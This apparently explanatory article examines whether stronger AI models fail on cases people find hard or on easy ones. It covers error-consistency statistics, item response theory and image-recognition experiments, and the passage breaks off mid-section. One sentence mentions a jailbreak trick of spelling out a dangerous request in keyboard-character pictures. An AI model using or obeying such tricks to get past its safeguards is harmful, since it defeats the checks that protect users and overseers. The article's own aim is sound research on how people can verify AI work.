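# Whether Stronger AI Models Fail Where Humans Struggle or in Ways Humans Would Not Expect

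## What the question asks and why it matters to people who check AI work

Residual errors are those an artificial intelligence (AI) model still makes once it handles most cases of a task correctly. Newer models tend to make fewer of them, but researchers disagree about where the remaining ones occur. A strong model may fail on cases people also find hard, roughly where a good human expert would, or on cases people find easy and would not think to check. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of it concerns programs that recognise images.

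Both sorts of error turned up in leading models in 2026. In February, OpenAI (2026) published one model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematical research. OpenAI at first thought the proof for problem 2 was probably right, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers published their commentary and outsiders analysed the argument further. These problems are slow work for trained people too. OpenAI estimated that a university department working in the right subjects could conceivably solve many of the ten in a week. A second batch followed in June, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten right.

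The contrasting kind of error occurs on questions that need no mathematics. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A child who can count and name colours could answer both, yet several models from different companies got them wrong. By then, AI had already helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, so it shows that such errors exist but doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

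### The terms, and three questions to keep apart

A humanly hard case is one that many people, or many people with the relevant training, get wrong or take a long time to solve. A genetics question that most of the public would get wrong may be routine for a geneticist, so a study that calls a case hard has to specify who finds it hard. Human difficulty is only one possible reason a model fails. A member of the First Proof team told Nature that the problems the models left unsolved in June tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas the proof needed. That distance could also make a problem hard for people, but it doesn't have to.

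An alien error is an error on a case that people find easy, or a wrong answer that people would hardly ever give. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses "alien" more broadly. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence", meaning that it works through non-human mechanisms. A system with such mechanisms could still make the mistakes people make.

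Some failures on easy tasks come from a missing skill rather than residual error. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people counted tangled loops correctly in all five pictures, and six leading models got all five wrong. A user who tries those models on a few such pictures will quickly find that out. The mug example is closer to the real problem, because the best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions in Kelly and colleagues' test correctly on a single try, so a few trials would probably not reveal the failures.

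A stronger model is one with higher general capability, which researchers measure by its score on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), users' ratings, the computing power used to train it, or its size. As models get stronger, the number of alien errors can fall while their share of all errors rises. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a thousand cases, 80 on cases people find hard and 20 on cases they find easy, and its successor makes 20 errors, ten of each kind. Errors on easy cases have halved, but they have gone from a fifth of all errors to half. The successor is better for an ordinary user on easy cases, but someone whose job is to find its mistakes now has to look for a larger share of them there.

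Two systems can miss the same exam question and choose different options, so which questions a model gets wrong is a separate matter from which wrong answers it gives. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. The errors clustered on questions where the science is still changing and on those that need Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability in light of new evidence. These results show agreement among models, but a researcher would also need to know which wrong options people choose before calling the answers human-like.

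Errors also differ in whether they come back when someone asks again. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models as tools for automating educational assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed outright on another run. Statisticians call an error that recurs in the same form bias, and one that changes from attempt to attempt variance. Repeating the question will often expose variance but not bias. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean getting the answer right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

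The answers to these questions can combine in any way. For example, a model might get a trivial sum wrong in one attempt out of four, each time giving the same wrong total that a careless person would give.

### Moravec's paradox and the jagged frontier

Before language models existed, people already suspected that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for humans. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the 1980s, and the idea became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these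 abilities, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels difficult only because people are not yet good at it.

A milder version of this claim is now common. In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) says that a task's difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

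Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks even this much is unproven. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that AI researchers have little reason to discuss most of the tasks that would count against it. For example, tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both. If researchers leave out such tasks and keep the ones where people and machines differ, they will find an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty whether or not it holds in general. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to any collection of amusing AI blunders. The paradox is also about whole skills, such as vision or chess, while residual errors are single failures within a skill that a model has mostly mastered, so Moravec could be right about skills and the question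 about the mugs would still be open.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes closer to the present dispute. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (September 2023), used it for the uneven boundary of what AI can do. Two tasks that look about equally difficult to a person may fall on opposite sides of that boundary. The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, gives the results. On a product innovation exercise, the consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. On a brand strategy case, where the answer depended on clues in interview notes, 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those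 with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to writing prompts. GPT-4 had handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many of the consultants accepted its answer.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the related phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, giving the example of a leading model that wrongly answered which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) thinks the 2023 paper probably inspired the phrase, in a note on its history titled *Phrase*; a co-author pointed Karpathy to the paper within minutes. Karpathy's usage stresses failure on very easy problems, whereas the consultants' brand strategy case was difficult, though most of them could solve it unaided. Either way, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to whether the model can do it. Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that a person's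 skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but an AI system's does not.

### Three positions

In *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), the philosopher Philipp Koralus and the computer scientist Vincent Wang-Maścianica suggested that larger and more advanced models "may develop a tendency toward more human-like mistakes". They drew on a theory that people treat incoming information as raising a question and then settle that question as directly as they can. This habit usually leads to sound conclusions but sometimes to well-known fallacies. On this view, a model that learns good everyday reasoning from human text would also pick up the fallacies, even if the text contained few of them. On a set of 61 reasoning problems, the share of answers containing a predicted human fallacy rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 34% for GPT-4. However, the models' willingness to endorse such a fallacy when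 someone else stated it barely changed.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, security specialist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) compare AI errors with the human errors that societies have learned to guard against. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments. Such safeguards work because human mistakes follow familiar patterns. People make mistakes at the edges of what they know, and more often when tired or distracted. Someone who makes one calculus mistake is likely to make others, and people who are bad at calculus tend to say "I don't know" when asked about it. Schneier and Sanders find none of these patterns in language models. The errors come at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages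 eat goats. Its wrong answers also sound as confident as its right ones. A company that consults a model on strategy must therefore check that it will not "forget what money is", as well as that it can identify what makes a product profitable.

The essay is less absolute than its title. Schneier and Sanders grant that rewording a question can change a model's answer, much as rewording a poll changes people's answers, and that some tricks for getting a model to break its rules also work on people. Other tricks would not fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters. They propose training models to make mistakes that are easier to understand, and building new checks, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. This check would help most against errors that vary from attempt to attempt.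 The essay relies on examples and gives no counts, and the genetics results do not fit well with its claim that errors do not cluster, because the errors in those results were concentrated in particular kinds of question.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compares three families of models on questions ranked by how hard people expect them to be. It finds that models fail more often on harder questions but make mistakes at nearly every level, including the easiest. The paper uses addition to show how users can have a worse idea of when to doubt a model even though it has become far more accurate. Early models failed at 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for sums. Later ones could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to use them as calculators, but a model would then get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, perhaps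 after getting the same sum right in a different wording.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica address which wrong answer a model gives, while Zhou and colleagues address which questions it gets wrong. A model could fail mostly on hard questions, produce human fallacies there, and still get an occasional trivial sum wrong. The main conflict is between Zhou and colleagues and the claim that errors spread evenly. If a model were as likely to fail on a question about cabbages as on a calculus question, human difficulty would not predict its errors. All of these positions are weakened by their age. GPT-4 was the strongest model in both experiments, and Zhou and colleagues excluded systems that, like the leading models of 2026, use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques.

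The dispute matters to people who check AI work because it affects where they should direct their attention. Anyone who receives a proof of a research problem expects to read it closely, but close reading may not be enough. When AI answers to First Proof came out in February, Scientific American reported that experts soon began to question several that had looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days. Easy cases are simple to judge, but reviewers may not think to check them. Anyone who counts the mugs can see that the answer is wrong, but a reviewer who has just watched the model get through a page of algebra has little reason to count them. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy as writing, of the things AI does well and the things it does badly, that “it’s not always obvious which is which”. If the remaining errors are mainly on hard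 cases, checking needs more expert reviewers with more time. If many are on easy ones, someone has to check answers that don't look suspicious.

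## How to measure whether two systems fail on the same cases

How far a model's errors overlap with people's determines whether a reviewer should look for them among the hard cases or the easy ones. Judging whether the overlap is large requires comparing it with the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model work through the same 1,000 cases. The person gets 100 wrong, the model gets 50 wrong, and 20 of these errors are on the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, the model would still miss about five of the person's 100, because it misses 5% of all cases. The roughly 15 additional shared errors suggest that the two have some difficulties in common.

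Error consistency is a single number that measures how much two systems fail on the same cases. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced it in 2020 in *Beyond accuracy*, a paper on image recognition (not the educational assessment study of the same name). They applied Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for the agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong.

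### Error consistency step by step

The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong. In the example, both are wrong on 20 cases. Together they miss 130 cases (100 + 50 − 20), so both are right on the other 870. Observed agreement is therefore (870 + 20) / 1,000, or 0.89.

That sounds high, but it mostly reflects the fact that both are accurate. As Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The calculation therefore needs the agreement that two unrelated systems would reach. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, they are both right with probability p1p2 and both wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so:

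expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Here that is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Kappa compares the agreement above this level with the most there could be:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.21

A kappa of 0 means the two share as many errors as chance would produce, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. A negative value means each tends to be right where the other is wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other overlaps. In every row, the person misses 100 of the 1,000 cases.

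| Cases the model misses | Of these, cases the person also misses | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | Person's error rate on the cases the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0 | 10% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.890 | 0.860 | 0.21 | 40% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.64 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.910 | 0.892 | 0.17 | 100% |

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that the same formula can be written in terms of item difficulty. Kappa equals twice the covariance between whether the model gets each case right and the share of people who do, divided by (1 − expected). It rises when the model tends to fail where more people fail. A study with ten volunteers can therefore score a model once against the whole group instead of ten times against individuals. Athreya and Malladi tried both methods on 45 models, and the results never differed by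 more than 0.013.

The comparison only works if both systems are tested on the same cases. *Beyond accuracy* also recommends shuffling the order for each person. Otherwise, people who tire towards the end would err on the same late cases and appear to share a difficulty. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, sort a list by different methods but always produce the same output.

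### Why kappa falls as models improve

The last row of the table is the closest to the problem of residual errors. The model missed ten cases, all of which the person also missed. Its kappa is only 0.17, lower than the 0.21 of the model in the second row, which made 30 of its 50 errors on cases the person got right. This is because the person's other 90 errors all count as disagreements, and the more accurate model could remove those disagreements only by getting more cases wrong.

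Kappa can reach 1 only when the two systems are equally accurate. If a person is right on 90% of 1,000 cases, a model that misses 20 of them can reach a kappa of at most 0.31 with that person, and a model that misses one can reach at most 0.02. If only one of the two is perfect, kappa is exactly 0, and if both are, it is undefined because the formula divides by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best possible score on a well-known set of distorted images that human volunteers had classified. A hypothetical system designed to agree with the volunteers as closely as possible would reach an average kappa of 0.674, and it would have to get about a third of the images wrong to do so.

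A low kappa for a very accurate model therefore does not necessarily mean that its errors are unlike human ones. A drop in kappa between model generations is just as ambiguous unless researchers also report the highest kappa the newer model could have reached.

A simpler measure avoids this problem by comparing how often people fail on the cases the model misses with how often they fail overall. In the second row of the table, the person fails on 40% of the cases the model misses, against 10% of all cases. In the last row the figures are 100% and 10%. The person's additional errors don't lower the result, and the comparison is easier to explain to someone who has to check the work. Its weakness is that it relies on the cases the model misses, which may be few. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 55% for 20 out of 50, and from about 69% to 100% for ten out of ten.

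When errors are this rare, mistakes in the answer key start to matter. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, re-examined 3,259 undistorted photographs from earlier experiments. At least one person had misclassified 788 of them, and in at least 74 of those cases, about 9%, the label was ambiguous or otherwise faulty. Suppose the key is wrong for ten of the 1,000 cases in the example, and the person and a flawless model both give the true answer to all ten. They will be marked as sharing ten errors, as in the last row of the table, and the model will appear to fail only where people fail.

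Researchers usually deal with a shortage of errors by making the task harder. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann added noise or blur to their photographs because the networks they tested would otherwise have got at least 98% of them right. They acknowledge that differences found on degraded images may not carry over to clean ones. That limitation may be acceptable in a study of object recognition, but it matters more in a study of the errors that remain on ordinary cases, because blurring the images may replace those errors with different ones.

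### Kappa as copying, and its margin of error

It is hard to say what a kappa of 0.3 amounts to. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an interpretation. Imagine that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share c of the cases, and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy as the person. On the copied cases the two always agree. On the others they agree at the expected rate, so:

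observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × expected agreement

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives kappa = c. So if one of two equally accurate systems copied 30% of its results from the other, their kappa would be 0.3.

With unequal accuracies, kappa is the copying share multiplied by a factor that depends on the mismatch. In the running example, where kappa is 0.21, the model behaves as if it copied about 17% of its results from the person. If the person were copying from the model, the same kappa would imply about 32%. Klein, Meyen and colleagues point out that the factor disappears if people get exactly half of the cases right, and they recommend choosing such tasks when comparing models of different accuracy with people. This makes kappa easier to read, but unequal accuracies still limit how high it can go. If a person misses 500 of 1,000 cases and a model misses ten, all of them among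 the 500, kappa is 0.02.

Their other concern is that researchers often reported kappa without a margin of error. They estimate one by bootstrapping. A computer draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates kappa for this sample and repeats the procedure many times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results serves as the margin of error.

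These ranges are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval still spanned about 0.2 at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential set of image experiments. Intervals are especially wide when accuracy is close to perfect. At that accuracy, small samples also tend to underestimate kappa, because in some samples one of the two systems makes no errors, which gives a kappa of zero. In the running example, with 1,000 cases and a kappa of 0.21, the interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

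Klein, Meyen and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials from each system, with accuracy of about 75% and no higher than 90%. A model whose remaining errors are of interest will usually exceed 90%. Collecting 100 errors from a model that is right 99% of the time takes about 10,000 cases, and several people have to attempt each one.

### What people score against each other

People don't agree perfectly about what is difficult, so it would be unfair to expect a kappa of 1 from a model. The usual benchmark is the human-human ceiling, the average kappa between pairs of people. Athreya and Malladi found an average of 0.49 among ten volunteers who named the objects in 80 black silhouettes, with pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) divides each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other. It leaves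 out images so distorted that the volunteers were guessing, since guesses have no common human pattern for a model to match.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word, because a model can exceed it. Suppose that everyone misses the 50 hardest of the 1,000 cases, and that each person also makes 50 careless slips scattered at random over the rest. Two people would then both miss the 50 hard cases and, on average, two or three others, which gives a kappa of 0.47. A model that misses only the 50 hard cases has a higher kappa with each person, 0.64, because it makes none of their slips. The same example gives a benchmark for the simpler measure. On the cases one person misses, another person fails about 53% of the time, so if people fail 40% of the cases a model misses, the model is closer to human than it would seem from the 40% alone.

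The ceiling on kappa can also make models look worse than they should. Klein, Meyen and colleagues note that people tend to have similar accuracies, which allows a high kappa between them, whereas a model may be much more or much less accurate than the volunteers. Part of the gap between human-human and human-model agreement may therefore come from how many errors the model makes rather than which cases it gets wrong.

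### Whether they give the same wrong answer

Error consistency uses only right and wrong, so two systems that miss the same questions will score 1 even if they never choose the same wrong answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) describes two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. It also compares the problem to marking an exam. Two students who miss the same questions may have missed them because they were hard, but if the students keep choosing the same wrong options, they may have misunderstood the course in the same way, or the questions may have been ambiguous.

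Their measure, misclassification agreement, applies kappa to the wrong answers on the cases that both systems get wrong. Suppose the 20 shared errors in the running example are photographs of foxes and bears, and the person and the model each say "cat" ten times and "dog" ten times. If their choices were unrelated, they would match about half the time. If they match on 16 of the 20, misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

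The two measures can disagree even when people are compared with people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues found that volunteers looking at very low-contrast images agreed strongly about which ones they got wrong, but relatively little about what they mistook them for. Another kind of distortion produced the reverse pattern. They suggest that some distorted images contain a "false lead", a resemblance to one particular other object, which draws many observers to the same wrong answer. They found agreement on the wrong answer less informative for clear images because there were so few errors, and the same problem will often arise with strong models. The model in the last row of the table has only ten shared errors to compare.

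Misclassification agreement also needs answers that mean the same thing in every case, as the label "cat" does but option B on a multiple-choice exam doesn't. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem with a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and assumes that unrelated systems would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the running example were an exam with four options per question, CAPA would be 0.23 if both systems chose the same wrong option on each of the 20 questions they both got wrong, and 0.09 if they never did. Error consistency would be 0.21 either way. CAPA can also take account of the probability a model gives each option, which helps when two models are both nearly undecided and narrowly choose different answers.

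The assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options is questionable for exams, because exam writers often include a wrong option meant to be tempting. Two systems with little else in common may both choose it.

### Correlating difficulty, and what noise does to it

If many people have attempted every case, researchers can correlate the share of people who fail each case with the share of the model's attempts that fail. This uses more information than marking each case right or wrong, but it needs good data on both people and the model. If one person in ten would get a case wrong, there is a 35% chance that ten volunteers will all get it right. The case will then look as easy as one that nobody ever misses, and a model's failure on it might be mistaken for an error that humans wouldn't make.

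Noise of this sort lowers the correlation, so researchers try to estimate it. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic images look to people and to networks, randomly split 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the average ratings of the two groups, and repeated this 20 times. Half the raters give a noisier average than all of them, so a standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts the correlation r between halves into a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full group. If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability is 0.67.

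The effect on a comparison between people and models follows from a formula that *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) sets out:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one side × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between how difficult cases are for people and how difficult they are for a model is 0.8, and the reliability is 0.67 for the human data and 0.9 for the model's. The study will find a correlation of about 0.62. The model's reliability is below 1 whenever its errors change from one attempt to the next, so running each question only once also lowers the measured correlation.

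The formula can also rule out noise as the main explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* looks at which questions models answer differently after someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt. The questions affected in one model had almost no relation to those affected in another. On one benchmark, every model's pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75, so noise could have hidden only a small part of any real correlation.

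Papers differ in whether they correct the correlation for noise. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for noise by dividing by the square root, but reports the uncorrected correlation alongside people's agreement with each other, which serves as a ceiling. Either choice is reasonable, but readers need to know which correlation a paper reports, because an uncorrected 0.62 and a corrected 0.80 could describe the same data.

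### Item response theory

The share of people who fail a question depends on who took the test. A question looks harder if weak students happened to answer it. Item response theory deals with this by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, both on the same scale. In its simplest version:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%. If ability is one logit (the unit of the scale) higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is four logits higher, 98%. A fuller version also estimates how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and another adds the chance of guessing correctly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that most work on language models uses one of these three versions. It suggests that the method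 could place people and models on a common scale even if they had answered different questions, but reports that researchers have hardly begun to use it this way.

The standard model gives each question the same difficulty for every test-taker. A researcher who fits it to people and language models together therefore assumes that both find the same questions hard, which is the point in dispute. Researchers can test this assumption by looking for differential item functioning, meaning questions that are harder for one group than for another group of the same ability.

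Such questions are common even when all the test-takers are AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English versions of benchmark questions with versions in other languages. On average, 48% of the questions tested in a mathematics set and 32% of those in a broad general knowledge exam differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. Across both sets, the average shift in difficulty would change a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points on a question matched to its ability. If changing the language can alter the order of difficulty this much, it would be rash to assume that the order is the same for people and models.

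A more sophisticated estimate of how hard problems are for models doesn't match human ratings of difficulty more closely. *RIDE* (2025) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of mathematics problems from the answers of 35 language models, then compared the estimates with human ratings on a scale from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company. The models' average accuracy had a correlation of −0.52 with the human ratings, so the models tended to fail more on problems rated harder, but the relationship was far from perfect. The item response estimates matched the ratings about as well as average accuracy did. Even if models and people ranked problems in the same order of difficulty, they could still spread their answers differently over the options. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) checks for this separately and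 concludes that none of the 18 models it tested could reliably stand in for students when piloting an exam.

### How two opposite claims can both be true

Suppose that people find 900 of 1,000 cases easy and 100 hard, and that a model fails on 2% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones. One researcher could correctly report that the model is two and a half times as likely to fail on a hard case, and another that most of its errors are on easy cases. The model makes 18 errors on easy cases and five on hard ones, so 78% of its errors are where people would not expect them. Because there are nine easy cases for every hard one, the model's failure rate on hard cases would have to be nine times its rate on easy cases, or 18%, for hard cases to account for half of its errors.

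A reviewer can use the failure rates to decide where an hour of checking will find the most mistakes. On average, a hundred hard cases will contain five mistakes and a hundred easy ones only two. However, a reviewer who checks every hard case but no easy ones will miss 18 of the 23 mistakes.

The second claim also depends on the mixture of easy and hard cases, which a benchmark's designer chooses. If the same model took a test with 500 easy cases and 500 hard ones, it would make ten errors on the easy cases and 25 on the hard ones. Hard cases would now account for 71% of its errors, even though its behaviour had not changed. For someone who relies on the model at work, the mixture that matters is the one in their own work, which few benchmarks are designed to reproduce.

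Neither claim settles whether the errors are human-like, because that requires a comparison with people. Suppose that ordinary people fail on 5% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones, which is 10% overall. If all the cases within each group are equally difficult, the simplest item response model predicts that a person who fails on only 2% of the easy cases would still fail on about 32% of the hard ones. That person would make 18 errors on easy cases and 32 on hard ones. The AI model also makes 18 errors on easy cases, but only five on hard ones. Its errors are concentrated on easy cases because it makes so few on hard ones, and its error rate on easy cases is no higher than a very able person's.

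## Experiments that show people and networks the same images

Researchers have compared human and machine errors in object recognition for longer than in most areas because the comparison is easy to make. A photograph of a dog has an agreed label, a volunteer can name the animal in a second or two, and a computer can classify the same file. The early experiments used networks far weaker than current models, but they raised the still unanswered question of whether better networks make errors more like people's.

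### Sixteen networks in 2020

*Beyond accuracy*, the paper that introduced error consistency, drew on experiments in which volunteers saw an image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Researchers had converted the images to black silhouettes, line drawings or "cue conflict" images, which give an object the surface texture of a different object. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the ten people in each experiment with sixteen standard convolutional networks, which analyse small patches of an image and gradually combine the results. All sixteen had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories.

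The networks agreed with one another about which images were hard even more than people did. One pair with quite different designs reached a kappa of 0.79, but kappa between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and cue conflict images. On the cue conflict images, people averaged 0.33 against each other, while the widely used network ResNet-50 scored 0.07 against them. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, scored 0.08, so several years of rising accuracy had not made the errors more human. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.07.

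Results on the other images were mixed. On silhouettes, networks with better ImageNet scores made somewhat more human-like errors, but people were right 75% of the time and the networks 54%, and this difference alone would keep kappa below about 0.56. On unaltered photographs, the better networks made less human-like errors. This result is the most relevant to the question of residual errors, but it is weak evidence because it rests on two volunteers, and because both people and networks were right about 96% of the time, which left few errors to compare.

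Much of the agreement among networks came from photographs that were easy or hard for nearly all of them. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven very different models on ImageNet's test photographs. Almost all the models got the same 46% of the photographs right, and almost all got another 11.5% wrong. When the researchers removed both groups of photographs, agreement between many pairs of models fell close to zero.

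They also showed volunteers pairs of photographs, one that networks always got right and one that they always got wrong, and asked which would be easier for a network. The volunteers, who had no experience of machine learning, chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary photographs, what people consider difficult partly matches what is difficult for networks, which the results on line drawings would not have suggested. However, the test used only the two extremes, and it measured people's judgments of difficulty, not their own mistakes.

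### Fifty-two models and 17 kinds of altered image

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger experiment, with 85,120 answers from 90 volunteers on 17 sets of images. The alterations included blur, noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours. Each image again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but this time a patterned mask followed it to limit further processing by the brain. Some of the 52 models were trained on hundreds of millions of images. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million images paired with text.

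The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still tended to fail on different images from people. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was considerably more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. CLIP came closer to people on both measures.

The average combined two patterns. People did better than the models on five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict images and blurred images), and on these a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how human-like its errors were. On the other twelve, where the models did better than people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

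Models may seem to become more human-like until they overtake people, and then stop, partly because unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be. This limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as the model improves beyond it.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues recalculated the results with margins of error. The main finding, that people's errors agree with other people's more than models' errors do, still held. Most comparisons between neighbouring models were no longer supported, because every model's margin of error overlapped with that of the next model in the ranking. The overall ranking was fairly stable when the data were resampled, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original order, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The data are therefore enough to distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom, but not to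 show that a new model errs more like people than a slightly older one. The same problem affects Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their resemblance to the brain, which uses these human data. CLIP ranks first there on error consistency, but any of the top ten could be second.

Geirhos and colleagues found that training data influenced a network's errors more than its design did. On line drawings, two networks with different designs but the same training photographs had a kappa of 0.68. Two networks with the same design had a kappa of only 0.10 when one of them was trained on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. They suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to work on those images. If so, there is little reason to expect a better design alone to make a network's errors more like people's.

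### Sorting distortions by human difficulty

A slight blur and a slight loss of contrast may not be equally hard to see through, so averaging over all distortions can hide differences between models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore used the same data to put 65 combinations of distortion and strength on a single scale, based on how much each one lowered people's accuracy. They converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculated:

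difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

A more negative score means a harder condition. The conditions fell into four groups, from images people found about as easy as undistorted ones to images on which they were guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues compared the families of models on the two middle groups, which contain mild and severe distortions. For each model, they divided error consistency and misclassification agreement by the agreement among people, then averaged the results.

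Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, matched people most consistently. Here the term means CLIP and a similar model called BLIP, not chatbots. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. Under severe distortion, transformers did about as well as vision-language models, and convolutional networks fell behind both. The paper's introduction reverses the order of transformers and convolutional networks, but its abstract and detailed results match the order given here. No model came close to the human-human ceiling in either group.

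Mild distortion is closer to ordinary use than the other condition, and transformers matched people worst there even though they were often more accurate. This could mean that better networks are less likely to fail on the same images as people, but unequal accuracy may again explain part of the result. Dividing a model's kappa by the human ceiling doesn't correct for the lower maximum kappa that comes with higher accuracy.

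When images were mildly distorted, several models tended to fail on different ones from people. But when a model and a person both failed on an image, they often gave the same wrong answer, and this agreement was close to the level found between people. Some features of distorted images may lead both networks and people to the same mistake.

### Eighty silhouettes and newer models

The models in those studies are mostly image classifiers that few people would now use directly. Athreya and Malladi tested newer models, including 23 commercial ones from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 paper. They gave each of these 23 a silhouette and asked it to choose one of the 16 categories from a list. The other 22 were smaller open models, including standard image classifiers.

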